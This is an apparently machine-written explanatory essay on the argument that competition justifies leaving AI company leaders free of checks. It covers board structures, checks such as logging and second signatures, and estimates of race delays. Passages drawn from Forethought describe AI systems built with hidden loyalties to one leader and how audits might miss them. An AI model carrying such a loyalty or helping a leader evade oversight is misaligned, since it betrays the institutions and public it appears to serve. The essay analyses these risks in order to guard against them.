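# The Race Argument for Leaving AI Company Leaders Unconstrained, and the Replies to It

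## What leaders of AI companies can do, and what could check them

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the clearest cases; Meta and the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX compete with them. A few people run each company, and the race argument is about what they may do on their own authority. Its supporters hold that competition with rival laboratories, or with China, makes speed decisive, that leaders must be able to act alone to move fast enough, and that companies should therefore refuse or remove rules that bind their leaders. Opponents answer that such rules cause little delay, that they mainly restrict misuse, or that they matter most when the stakes are highest.

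The leader of an AI company is its chief executive, a controlling founder or another top executive who can direct its models, computing power and staff. A check on leaders is any rule or procedure that stops a leader from doing certain things alone, without a record or without consequences. In practice, the race argument comes up over one check at a time. For example, a director asks for a vote on some class of decisions, and the chief executive replies that the company does not have time to wait for one.

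### Why these leaders differ from other executives

Company law already provides a check on powerful executives by having a board of directors select and oversee the chief executive, whose team hires and manages everyone else. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes this as the basic form of corporate governance. Frontier AI makes this oversight harder because of what the product can do and because the people in charge get to use it first.

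AI companies use new models internally before anyone outside can use them. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect some of the strongest systems never to be released, because a company gains so much from automating its own research and has reason to hide its progress from rivals. The company's leaders can then use a system that no customer, competitor or regulator has seen.

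The internal version may also have fewer safeguards. According to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the arrival of advanced AI, employees had access to "helpful-only" models with few safety guardrails some months before the public got a more restricted version. Stix and colleagues think it plausible that companies use their internal systems with little scrutiny and incomplete guardrails, but they know of no public evidence either way. As models become more dangerous, Forethought expects ordinary employees to lose access to the strongest versions, while a chief executive could demand unmonitored use on grounds such as productivity. Leaders also influence who gets computing power, so they could give their own projects more of it.

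A company's staff can also check its leader. The head of a bank who wants to do something illegal needs accountants, lawyers and engineers to go along with it, and any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a reporter. Forethought counts this reluctance among the crucial checks on power throughout history. AI that does the same work removes the check, unless someone has built it to refuse such requests. AI companies still need human researchers, and the researchers need the models, so many people see what goes on. That could change if AI takes over the research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing for Anthropic's public share offering, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the company's core business plan to be AI that improves AI.

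### Forethought's three risk factors

A Forethought report assesses how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. It identifies three risk factors.

One is AI that is loyal to a single leader, meaning that it follows the leader's instructions even when they conflict with the law or the institution's rules. A leader who has replaced staff with such systems no longer has to win anyone's support. Forethought does not expect AI to be built this way by default, since many people will press for systems that obey the law. The worry is that leaders could get loyal systems anyway, because they have authority, an interest in obedient AI, and less scrutiny during crises.

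An AI system might also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve a company or the public while favouring one person's interests. Forethought thinks executives at a leading AI company are the most likely to arrange this, and in 2025 judged that doing it unnoticed in a prominent system would be very difficult. It could become easier as AI does more of the development work and fewer people watch it. Detection methods will also improve, and Forethought's report leaves open whether concealment or detection will improve more. Auditors could still miss a hidden loyalty if they have weaker AI than the company they inspect, or too little access.

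The remaining factor is exclusive access, where only a few people can use superhuman abilities in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion or hacking. If many people had those abilities, they could keep one another in check. Exclusive access is dangerous even where governments and armies have not adopted AI widely, whereas the two kinds of loyalty matter most once they have. Exclusive access also makes both kinds of loyalty easier to obtain, so the risks compound.

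Forethought's report, published in April 2025, is about AI systems that surpass top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. Forethought stated that all three factors depended on capabilities much more advanced than those available at the time, and noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought such systems plausible within five or ten years. AI has advanced a great deal since, so the comparison with early 2025 doesn't show how far away such systems are now. The report's evidence consists of reasoning about incentives, comparisons with past coups and invented scenarios, as there was no actual AI-enabled coup to examine.

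Checks on leaders can be worth having even to prevent misuse much less serious than a coup. Leader misuse means a leader using the company's AI to gain power or advantage that they have no right to. Examples include a chief executive having a model search staff messages to find out who criticised the company to a journalist, or having it plan a secret campaign against a troublesome director. Neither requires superhuman AI. Asking the same model for a product plan, or buying too many chips on its advice, may be a mistake but is not misuse.

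### Six kinds of check

Forethought recommends some version of each of the following. Most of the examples are simple inventions.

- A rule in a model specification. The specification is the written document that says how a company's AI models should behave and what they should refuse, and the company trains its models to follow it. Example: the models refuse to help anyone, the chief executive included, to plant a hidden loyalty in a later model.
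- Multi-party authorization, a rule that an action needs the approval of at least two people, whatever their rank. Example: nobody can open a version of the model without safeguards until a second person, from the security team, agrees.
- Logging with review. The company records who used a model and for what, and somebody other than the user reads the record. Example: two reviewers go through the chief executive's sessions with the strongest internal model every month.
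- Board notice or approval. Notice means that directors hear of a step before the leader takes it; approval means that the leader cannot take it until they agree. Example: the chief executive must tell the board before giving a small team sole use of a new model.
- Outside audit. People who do not work for the company inspect its models, training data or records. Example: an independent firm looks for hidden loyalties in a new model before the company uses it to build the next one.
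- Protected reporting by staff. Employees can take a concern to the board or a public authority through a secure channel, and the company may not punish them for it. Example: an executive tells an engineer to switch off logging for one account, and the engineer reports it and keeps the job.

Real arrangements combine these kinds of check. Anthropic's outside trustees, for example, have a right to advance notice of certain key actions by the board, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. This is a notice check applied one level higher. Stix and colleagues propose giving staff tiered access to internal systems according to need, with a standing technical team and a standing oversight board to enforce the tiers.

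Refusals, second signatures and board approvals can stop an act before it happens. Logs, audits and staff reports mainly raise the odds that somebody finds out. Forethought explains that a company would want both kinds because some misuse looks just like legal work, such as lobbying, and the pattern shows only across many sessions. But finding misuse helps little unless whoever finds it, or someone they can reach, can act on it.

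A determined leader could also abolish the checks. Forethought concedes that this is a real risk for many of them and gives two replies. First, the leader has no authority to remove some safeguards, such as government oversight or the terms of a government contract. Second, many people who would take power if it were easy would not work to create the opportunity, so even a removable check could prevent most attempts. The second reply is a guess about character, though a reasonable one. The strength of any check inside the company depends largely on who can overrule or dismiss the leader.

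### Who can outvote or remove the leader

A board can dismiss a chief executive, and shareholders ordinarily elect the board. A founder with more than half the votes therefore controls the people who are supposed to oversee the chief executive.

Control is clearest at Meta. *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025), written for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, put Mark Zuckerberg's share of the votes there at over 60% and named Larry Page and Sergey Brin as the controlling voters at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Share structures of this sort tend to last, but the Meta and Alphabet entries are a year older than the rest. SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), its filing for a stock-market listing, names Musk as chief executive. The figure in *SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk* (Mullick, 2026) is for a possible merged company, not for SpaceX as it stands.

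OpenAI and Anthropic have more unusual designs. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, according to Stokel-Walker's *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* described the Foundation as still in control on December 4, 2026. Anthropic splits power between a trust and the founders, according to its *Form S-1* (2026). This arrangement was introduced with the public offering, which Anthropic (2026) priced on November 18 and expected to close two days later.

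| Company | Leader | Who can outvote or remove the leader | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | The board, whose members the nonprofit Foundation appoints and can remove | December 2026, EconoTimes |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive, with six co-founders | The board, most of whose members a trust elects and can remove. Other shareholders cannot outvote the co-founders on general matters | November 2026, Anthropic |
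| Google (Alphabet) | The chief executive; Page and Brin as controlling founders | The board can remove the chief executive. Nobody can outvote Page and Brin if they act together | October 2025, Renta |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, founder and chief executive | Nobody can outvote Zuckerberg | October 2025, Renta |
| SpaceX | Musk, chief executive | Nobody could outvote Musk after a merger with Tesla that left Musk 56% of the votes | November 2026, Mullick |

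A board needs allies as well as formal power to check a company's leader. OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, but employees revolted and investors pressed for a reversal. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were on their way out. Staff reluctance can restrain a leader, but in this case the staff helped bring him back. The episode was not a clean test of a safety check, because, according to Stokel-Walker, an independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust and not to fears about AI safety.

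OpenAI has since given a Safety and Security Committee within the nonprofit the authority to halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Altman or a designated substitute still makes the first decision on whether a model is safe enough. The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, reports that nine of the nonprofit Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, which means they oversee themselves.

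Anthropic's trust elects four of seven directors, and the founders elect the other three through a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote. No founder can cast that vote alone. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow the split among public shareholders. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' holding company for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

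The trust's majority on the board gives it less control than it seems to. Trustees have no authority over daily management and can influence it only through the directors they choose (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). When the trust names a "designated" director among its four, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a staff vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes. Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

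In October 2026, one of the four board seats that the trust fills was vacant, so the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the chief executive could break a tie under the charter in force before the offering. Anyone relying on the trust to restrain the chief executive therefore needs to know whether the vacant seat has been filled.

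### Two things that are not checks on leaders

Checking a company's leaders is different from slowing AI development, though people often treat the first as a way of doing the second. Slowing development limits how fast a company, or the whole industry, makes its models more capable, whoever is in charge. A company could adopt all six kinds of check and still start its next training run on schedule, if the approvals arrived in time, and a company whose chief executive answers to nobody could pause for a year. Mowshowitz sees this difference in Anthropic's position, which is to bring in outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals but to slow down only if the industry does so together.

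Regulation of AI products governs what a company may release or sell, and in what condition, but a leader can misuse a model that has not been released. Stix and colleagues, however, examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that in most cases the word "deploy" could extend to use inside the company. Even a law that covered internal use would mostly address whether the system is dangerous, while a check on leaders has to establish whether a leader had the right to use it for a particular purpose, and who else knew.

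Some measures both check a company's leader and slow its work. When OpenAI's committee halts a release, it overrules the chief executive and delays a product, so the complaint about lost time applies. That complaint is not a reason to reject logging the chief executive's own sessions, which can be done while work continues.

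## Stating the race argument so that it can be tested

Lost time is only one part of the race argument. A chief executive who tells a director that China will not wait for a board vote is relying on several claims, but has usually stated only one. For example, a leader needs five premises to argue that the race justifies rejecting a rule that a second person must approve access to a model without safeguards. Evidence can help to test each premise.

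1. Being first brings a large and lasting advantage. (What does the runner-up lose, and for how long?)
2. The rival who would otherwise win is worse. (Worse than this company under this leader, without the check?)
3. The margin is small enough for delay to matter. (How much does one lost day lower the chance of staying ahead?)
4. Checks on leaders cause such delay, leak secrets or block bold decisions. (How many days does a particular check cost, on which decisions, and do companies under one person's command really move faster?)
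5. The harm that the checks prevent is smaller than the harm they do. (How likely and how bad is misuse by a leader, and does the answer change as AI becomes more powerful?)

If all five hold, the leader concludes that the company should refuse the check, or remove one it already has.

### The premises at their strongest

Most advantages in software fade as competitors copy them. Supporters of the race argument think AI is different because a company with the best model can use it to do AI research and build the next one sooner, so its lead could grow. A government that got such a model first might also gain a military advantage before anyone could match it.

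Supporters usually have China in mind as the rival, and they expect its government to use powerful AI for surveillance and coercion. For an American company, the rival may be another laboratory that takes less care. Supporters need only claim that the rival would be a worse winner than the company's own leader. But they should compare the rival with the company as it would be without the check. A leader who can secretly use the model against directors, staff or a government may be no better than the rival.

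Whether a delay matters depends on how far apart the competitors are. A company three years ahead or three years behind can lose a week without changing the outcome. A week could decide the outcome if two developers are nearly level and the advantage goes to whoever finishes first.

Checks could hurt a company in three ways. Approvals can be delayed when the people who must give them are unavailable or unconvinced. Each extra reviewer who knows about an unreleased model could leak information about it or be hacked. Committees also tend to avoid choices that their members might later have to defend, so they may never approve a risky but correct bet. Even a check that causes no delay, such as logging the chief executive's sessions with the strongest model, can create a risk of leaks, because the log would be valuable to a spy.

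A supporter of the race argument can say that a new check would prevent little harm, because most chief executives don't want to misuse their company's AI, and the law, their reputation and their staff already deter most of those who might. On this view, the check would slow the company every week in return for a little extra protection against an unlikely event.

### Why the conclusion needs all five

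The premises fit together as a piece of arithmetic:

expected cost of a check = loss if the rival wins × fall in the chance of winning per day of delay × days of delay

The size of the loss depends on how much being first is worth and how bad the rival is. Leaks and blocked decisions can be included by estimating how many days of the lead they would take away. Because the terms multiply, the loss is close to zero if any one of them is, even if the others are enormous. So even if defeat by China would be catastrophic, that is no reason to refuse a check that delays nothing, leaks nothing and blocks no useful decision.

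The last premise compares this loss with the check's expected benefit, which is the fall in the chance of misuse multiplied by the damage misuse would do. So a check can be worth having even if it slows the company in a close race against a terrible rival.

What counts as a loss also depends on who is judging. If the rival is another American company that is just as careful, an investor may still care about lost sales. An official has much less reason to care, and an employee who joined out of concern for safety may have none.

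People can find every premise plausible and still be too confident in the conclusion. Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give all five together about a 33% chance. But two of them are hard to hold together. If being first brings decisive power, a leader who misuses the winning system has that power too, so the higher the stakes someone claims for the race, the harder it is for them to treat misuse as a minor harm.

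Even if all five premises are true, they do not quite justify refusing a check, because a faster version of it might serve the same purpose. For example, if getting a second signature takes too long at night, the security team can keep someone on call.

### Hamilton's case for a single executive

The classic argument for putting one person in charge comes from Alexander Hamilton, who wanted Americans to ratify a constitution with a single president. In *Federalist 70*, dated March 15, 1788, he argued that good government needs an energetic executive, and that having one person in charge provides that energy. One man, he wrote, would generally act with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" than a group. His list closely matches the complaints about checks on AI company leaders: committees block bold decisions, reviewers leak secrets, and approvals take time. Hamilton also warned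 that leaders who share authority will disagree, and that their disagreements could paralyse a government in an emergency.

Hamilton also thought that an executive in a republic had to be safe, which required "a due dependence on the people" and "a due responsibility". He thought a single president would be easier to hold responsible, because members of a group can blame one another. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Federalist No. 70*, which prints the essay with a summary, notes his view that the people would watch a single executive "more narrowly" than a group. Hamilton held nearly the opposite view of speed in legislatures, where he thought disagreement encourages deliberation and restrains the majority.

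Hamilton thought it wise for Britain to give its king a council that would answer for its advice, because nobody could hold the king himself to account. An American president would be personally responsible, so a council would only help him avoid blame. By that reasoning, a chief executive whom the board can dismiss in practice has a better claim to act alone than a founder whom nobody can outvote, such as Zuckerberg at Meta.

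*Federalist 70* therefore supports some checks and counts against others. Logs, audits and protected reports by staff help directors hold a leader responsible by informing them of what the leader does. A rule that two people must agree is harder to reconcile with Hamilton's essay, because it divides the decision. Hamilton could also take for granted elections and a Congress with power over money, so a company that borrows his argument for a single executive has to find substitutes for them.

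### The case for founder control

Founders make a related argument for keeping control of their companies. When Google went public in 2004, Larry Page and Sergey Brin wrote to investors that shares with extra votes would make it easier for managers to follow a long-term, innovative approach and harder for outsiders to take over or influence the company.

The argument has some force in AI. A company has to commit money to chips and data centres long before it knows whether the models that run on them will be profitable. Investors who can't judge the technology may lose patience after one bad year and replace the founder just before the investment pays off. A founder with secure voting control can keep going. That control might even improve safety, by letting the founder refuse when investors want to release a model early.

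Whether founder-controlled firms do better is an empirical question. Even if they do, that supports giving founders secure votes and a long time in office, not letting them act alone or in secret. Zuckerberg could keep all his votes at Meta and still let two reviewers read the logs of his sessions with the company's models. The founder-control argument is strongest against checks that let shareholders or directors overturn a long-term plan, and it has little to do with whether a second person must approve access to a model without safeguards.

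OpenAI's founders argued over control in 2017, and all of them wanted to beat Google. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that, if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In autumn 2017, according to a timeline from OpenAI (2024), Musk demanded majority equity, "absolute control" and the post of chief executive in a planned for-profit company. The others refused. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that the structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work). OpenAI says that when Musk left, he said Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one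 himself.

The two sides disagree about what Musk intended. PBS reported that at the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk testified that he had at first sought a majority stake and four of seven board seats, but that his share would have shrunk as the company grew. According to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Musk Wanted Control of OpenAI* (2026), Altman told the jury that Musk had insisted on control early on and would not sign a contract limiting it.

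OpenAI's lawyer told the court that Musk ultimately cared about winning the race with Google (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Altman testified that Musk wanted to be in charge because he was unwilling to trust others with consequential decisions and had a rule of joining only ventures that he controlled (Quartz, 2026). Neither of Altman's reasons is about speed. Both accounts come from Musk's opponents in court, so they are poor evidence of his motives, but they agree that he asked for control at the start.

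Sutskever and Brockman could want to beat Google and still think that doing so did not justify giving one person control. The dispute also suggests asking leaders for a written end date when they claim to need a free hand only temporarily. If Musk and his co-founders had agreed on one, they would have had much less to argue about in court.

### What officials have argued against

People who object to a check on a company's leader may quote a politician or a well-known essay about the race, but most of the familiar quotations don't address such checks.

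Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an influential early version of the race argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. It argued that AI far beyond human ability would bring a decisive military advantage, that even a lead of months over China could matter, and that American laboratories guarded their secrets badly. These claims support the premises about the prize, the rival and the margin. But Aschenbrenner was criticizing poor security, and he expected the government to take charge of the most powerful AI under a proper chain of command, so the essays don't support leaving a company's chief executive in sole control of it.

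In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). Adamson and Madhani (2025) described the speech as a warning that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, and as a rebuke to Europe.

Three months later, in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, an interviewer asked Vance whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. "I don't know," he answered. He worried that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI", meaning AI run by the People's Republic of China. Vance was talking about a pause by a whole country. His worry does not apply to a company that logs its leader's use of a model, because logging does not pause anything.

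Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, came closer to addressing command. His strategy memo of January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026) states that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. The second quotation is close to the premise that checks prevent less harm than they cause, although the memo doesn't estimate either risk. Hegseth also set up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute, and he asked for "single accountable leaders" on seven projects.

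The changes targeted the Pentagon's own slow procedures for certification, contracting, hiring and data sharing. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth announced them at SpaceX's headquarters. He did not ask for company leaders to have the same freedom. His project leaders have superiors and must show progress every month. Officials who refuse a request for data must justify the refusal within seven days, and the waiver board cannot set aside the law. A company that copied this model would give its leader deadlines, a supervisor and a record, which is more oversight than some founders have now.

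The memo also tells the department to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military work. That could weaken the rules in a model specification. But the memo covers only lawful military uses, so a chief executive planning a secret campaign against a director could not rely on it.

In September 2026, after Amodei called for the industry to slow down and Altman and Musk agreed, President Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that some regulation was necessary, without saying what kind, and argued that winning would help with the risks. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*).

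Trump was rejecting a slowdown and new regulation, but his remarks about company leaders don't support leaving them unconstrained. He wrote that his administration had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over their companies and had already stopped people in AI from doing bad things. If this is an argument for undivided command, it places that command with the president. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, did say that Altman and Amodei could control the pace of AI without a regulatory framework. That would leave decisions about pace to the companies, but it does not settle who inside a company may overrule the chief executive.

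None of these people argued that a chief executive should be free of the board, logs or a second signature. A leader who quotes them against such a check is extending their argument. The quotations may support the claims about the prize and the rival, but the leader still has to show that the check causes delay, leaks secrets or leads to worse decisions, and that this harm outweighs the benefit.

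### The charge of self-interest

Critics of the AI companies say that talk of a race serves the companies' interests, since a firm defending its country can ask for fewer rules and more help. Zuckerberg prepared a similar argument for a Senate hearing in 2018. A press photograph of his notes showed that he planned to answer the idea of breaking up Facebook by saying that it would strengthen Chinese companies.

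The technology writer Alvin Wang Graylin goes further and rejects the common belief that China will keep going and win if America slows down. He calls it "complete BS" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*.

Opponents of regulation also accuse its supporters of selfish motives. In September 2026, Vance said it felt "a little bit weird" for leading AI companies to beg for regulation, and he compared their request to a Trojan horse (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies dismissed the calls for a slowdown as overblown or self-serving. If an accusation of selfish motives were enough to refute a position, it would refute both the case for racing and the case for slowing down.

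A claim can be true even if the person making it has something to gain. Zuckerberg would benefit if people believed that breaking up Facebook helps China, but breaking it up might still help China. Graylin's objection is more useful than the charge of self-interest because it is about what China would do if America slowed down, and other people can look for evidence about that.

Motive does matter when a claim rests on the word of someone who gains from it. Outsiders can study China's computing power without asking any chief executive, but the main source for how long a check would delay a company may be the leader it would bind. A director who hears that requiring a second signature would delay the company by weeks can ask to see the last twenty requests for access, with the time of each request and reply.

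## Estimating what a delay costs in the race

When a chief executive refuses a check because rivals are close, a director should ask which rivals. The leading American AI companies are usually no more than a few months apart, so losing a month could matter between them. The United States is further ahead of China and has far more computing power to rebuild a lead.

### The lead among American companies

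In November 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Amodei knows Anthropic's unreleased models but not those of its rivals. He was also explaining Anthropic's self-imposed delay, which looks like a bigger sacrifice if the race is close.

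OpenAI's setbacks in 2026 give a rough idea of how much a delay matters. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a Forethought article, Parrack (2026) reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release together delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. OpenAI might have been further ahead without these setbacks, but it still has one of the strongest public models. Parrack adds that a steadier pace might have avoided some of them and been no slower overall.

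### The lead over China

Estimates of China's lag changed direction within four months. In July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese advances that were putting pressure on American companies. By late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag could reach nine months. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about Chinese companies' chip supply, describes the American lead as growing from between three and six months to nine months. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

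A lag in months usually means the time Chinese developers take to match an American model's test results, so it depends on the test. It can also shrink when one strong Chinese model comes out. A leader who quotes one month's figure is giving weak evidence about who will be ahead in a year.

The gap in computing power is larger and harder to close quickly. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, examines a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They concluded that the working chips have about as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick. SpaceX's Colossus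 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity.

Cottier and Bye give the estimate a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. The gap is large even at the top of that range, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

One site is not a country, though, and national comparisons vary with what people count:

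- Parrack puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one.
- Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put data-centre capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China, a ratio of only about 2.3 to one. This measures electrical power, so it takes no account of how much computing each chip does with it.
- Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. That compares two chip suppliers, and Chinese companies have also used Nvidia's chips.

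Parrack's ratio is the most relevant of these because it compares AI computing power in the two countries. More computing power speeds up research, but less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. On those figures, an American laboratory that lost one day in every seven would still do research about 1.6 times as fast as its Chinese rival. The advantage would be smaller if China pooled its computing power in one project while American companies kept theirs separate, an objection Parrack considers.

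The US government has been trying to widen the gap. On November 16, 2026, it announced rules to stop overseas data centres with advanced chips from supplying computing power to China-based companies (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). In the same month, reports in China described new limits that DeepSeek had placed on free users of its models to save computing power.

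### How much Chinese companies depend on American models

Chinese developers have also relied on distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In November 2026 Reuters reported, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that the US government sees distillation as the main reason for the narrower gap, according to an unnamed American official. But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

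The next year may help settle the matter, because American companies are making distillation harder. If the official is right, Chinese models should fall further behind as their developers lose access to American models. But a longer lag could also come from the shortage of chips, because The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the government and American laboratories tightening restrictions at the same time.

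How much a delay shortens the American lead depends partly on how much Chinese companies learn from American models. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that if they learn a lot, an American slowdown would also slow them, because they would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. A one-day delay in America would then shorten the lead by less than a day.

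Theft could shrink the American lead by far more than a few days. Parrack warns that China could erase much or all of it overnight by stealing a model or the methods behind it. A rule that makes theft harder might therefore preserve more of the lead than the delay it causes would use up.

### What China would do if America slowed down

Nobody has been able to test Graylin's claim that China would not simply carry on and win if the United States slowed down, because the United States has not done so. The two governments have begun to talk about AI accidents, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. But a country's willingness to report accidents is weak evidence that it would slow down.

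People who want slower development also plan for the possibility that China refuses to slow down. Amodei opposes a pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he would pursue coordination with China while keeping export controls. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would go further. Its *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), by Eli Lifland, recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then negotiating. If China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would have America resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race.

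China's response matters a great deal when judging a national pause, but much less when judging a rule that a second person must approve access to a model without safeguards. The Chinese government is unlikely to change its AI policy because of an approval procedure inside one American company, so a director can judge the rule by how many days of delay it causes.

### What Anthropic's six-week delay cost

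Anthropic recently chose to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and said that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

Lifland estimates that the policy will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from a computer model of AI research as a feedback loop, in which computing power and research ability determine how fast research advances, and faster research produces AI that is better at research. The forecasters run the model with and without a policy and compare the dates at which AI reaches certain milestones. They report medians because the results vary widely.

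The estimate is much shorter than six weeks because only the pretraining run is delayed. Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving existing models, and when pretraining starts in January, it can use what they have learned, which makes up for much of the lost time. Amodei was describing the delay to one training run, while Lifland was describing the resulting delay in reaching later AI capabilities.

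Anthropic also promised a shorter wait that, under the same model of the race, would set it back more. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismissed this wait as far too short. But it recurs with every new frontier model, and each time it keeps researchers from using the best available tool to build the next one. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

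Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They explain that even a repeated wait has a limited effect, because researchers keep working with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. A limit on computing power would cause a much longer delay. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate the effect of letting companies use only 15% of their computing power for research on new capabilities.

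| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late, once, while other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 37 days to superintelligence | Lifland; Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait of the same kind | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
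| 15% limit on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to the point where AI rapidly improves itself | Larsen and Dean |

So the length of a wait is a poor guide to how much time is lost in the race. In the model, the time lost is less than a tenth of the wait's length for the single six-week wait, and about twice its length for the repeated 60-day wait.

There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay. The AI Futures Project also wants a much longer slowdown than Anthropic has offered, and a low estimate supports its complaint that Anthropic is doing too little. Outsiders also can't be sure when Anthropic would otherwise have started pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply reached a natural break between models.

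The results also depend on assumptions about research itself. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapted the model by assuming that AI improves more slowly at judging whether a result has real value, which is hard to measure. This moved the date when AI outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. Because one assumption can move a milestone by 20 months, "two to three days" is only a rough estimate. The explanation for the low number is more reliable because it is based on the fact that Anthropic kept doing research.

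The effect of a delay on a company's lead also depends on whether its competitors wait too. If every company waited 14 days, they would all arrive later in roughly the same order, but if only Anthropic waited, its lead over the others would shrink by the full 14 days.

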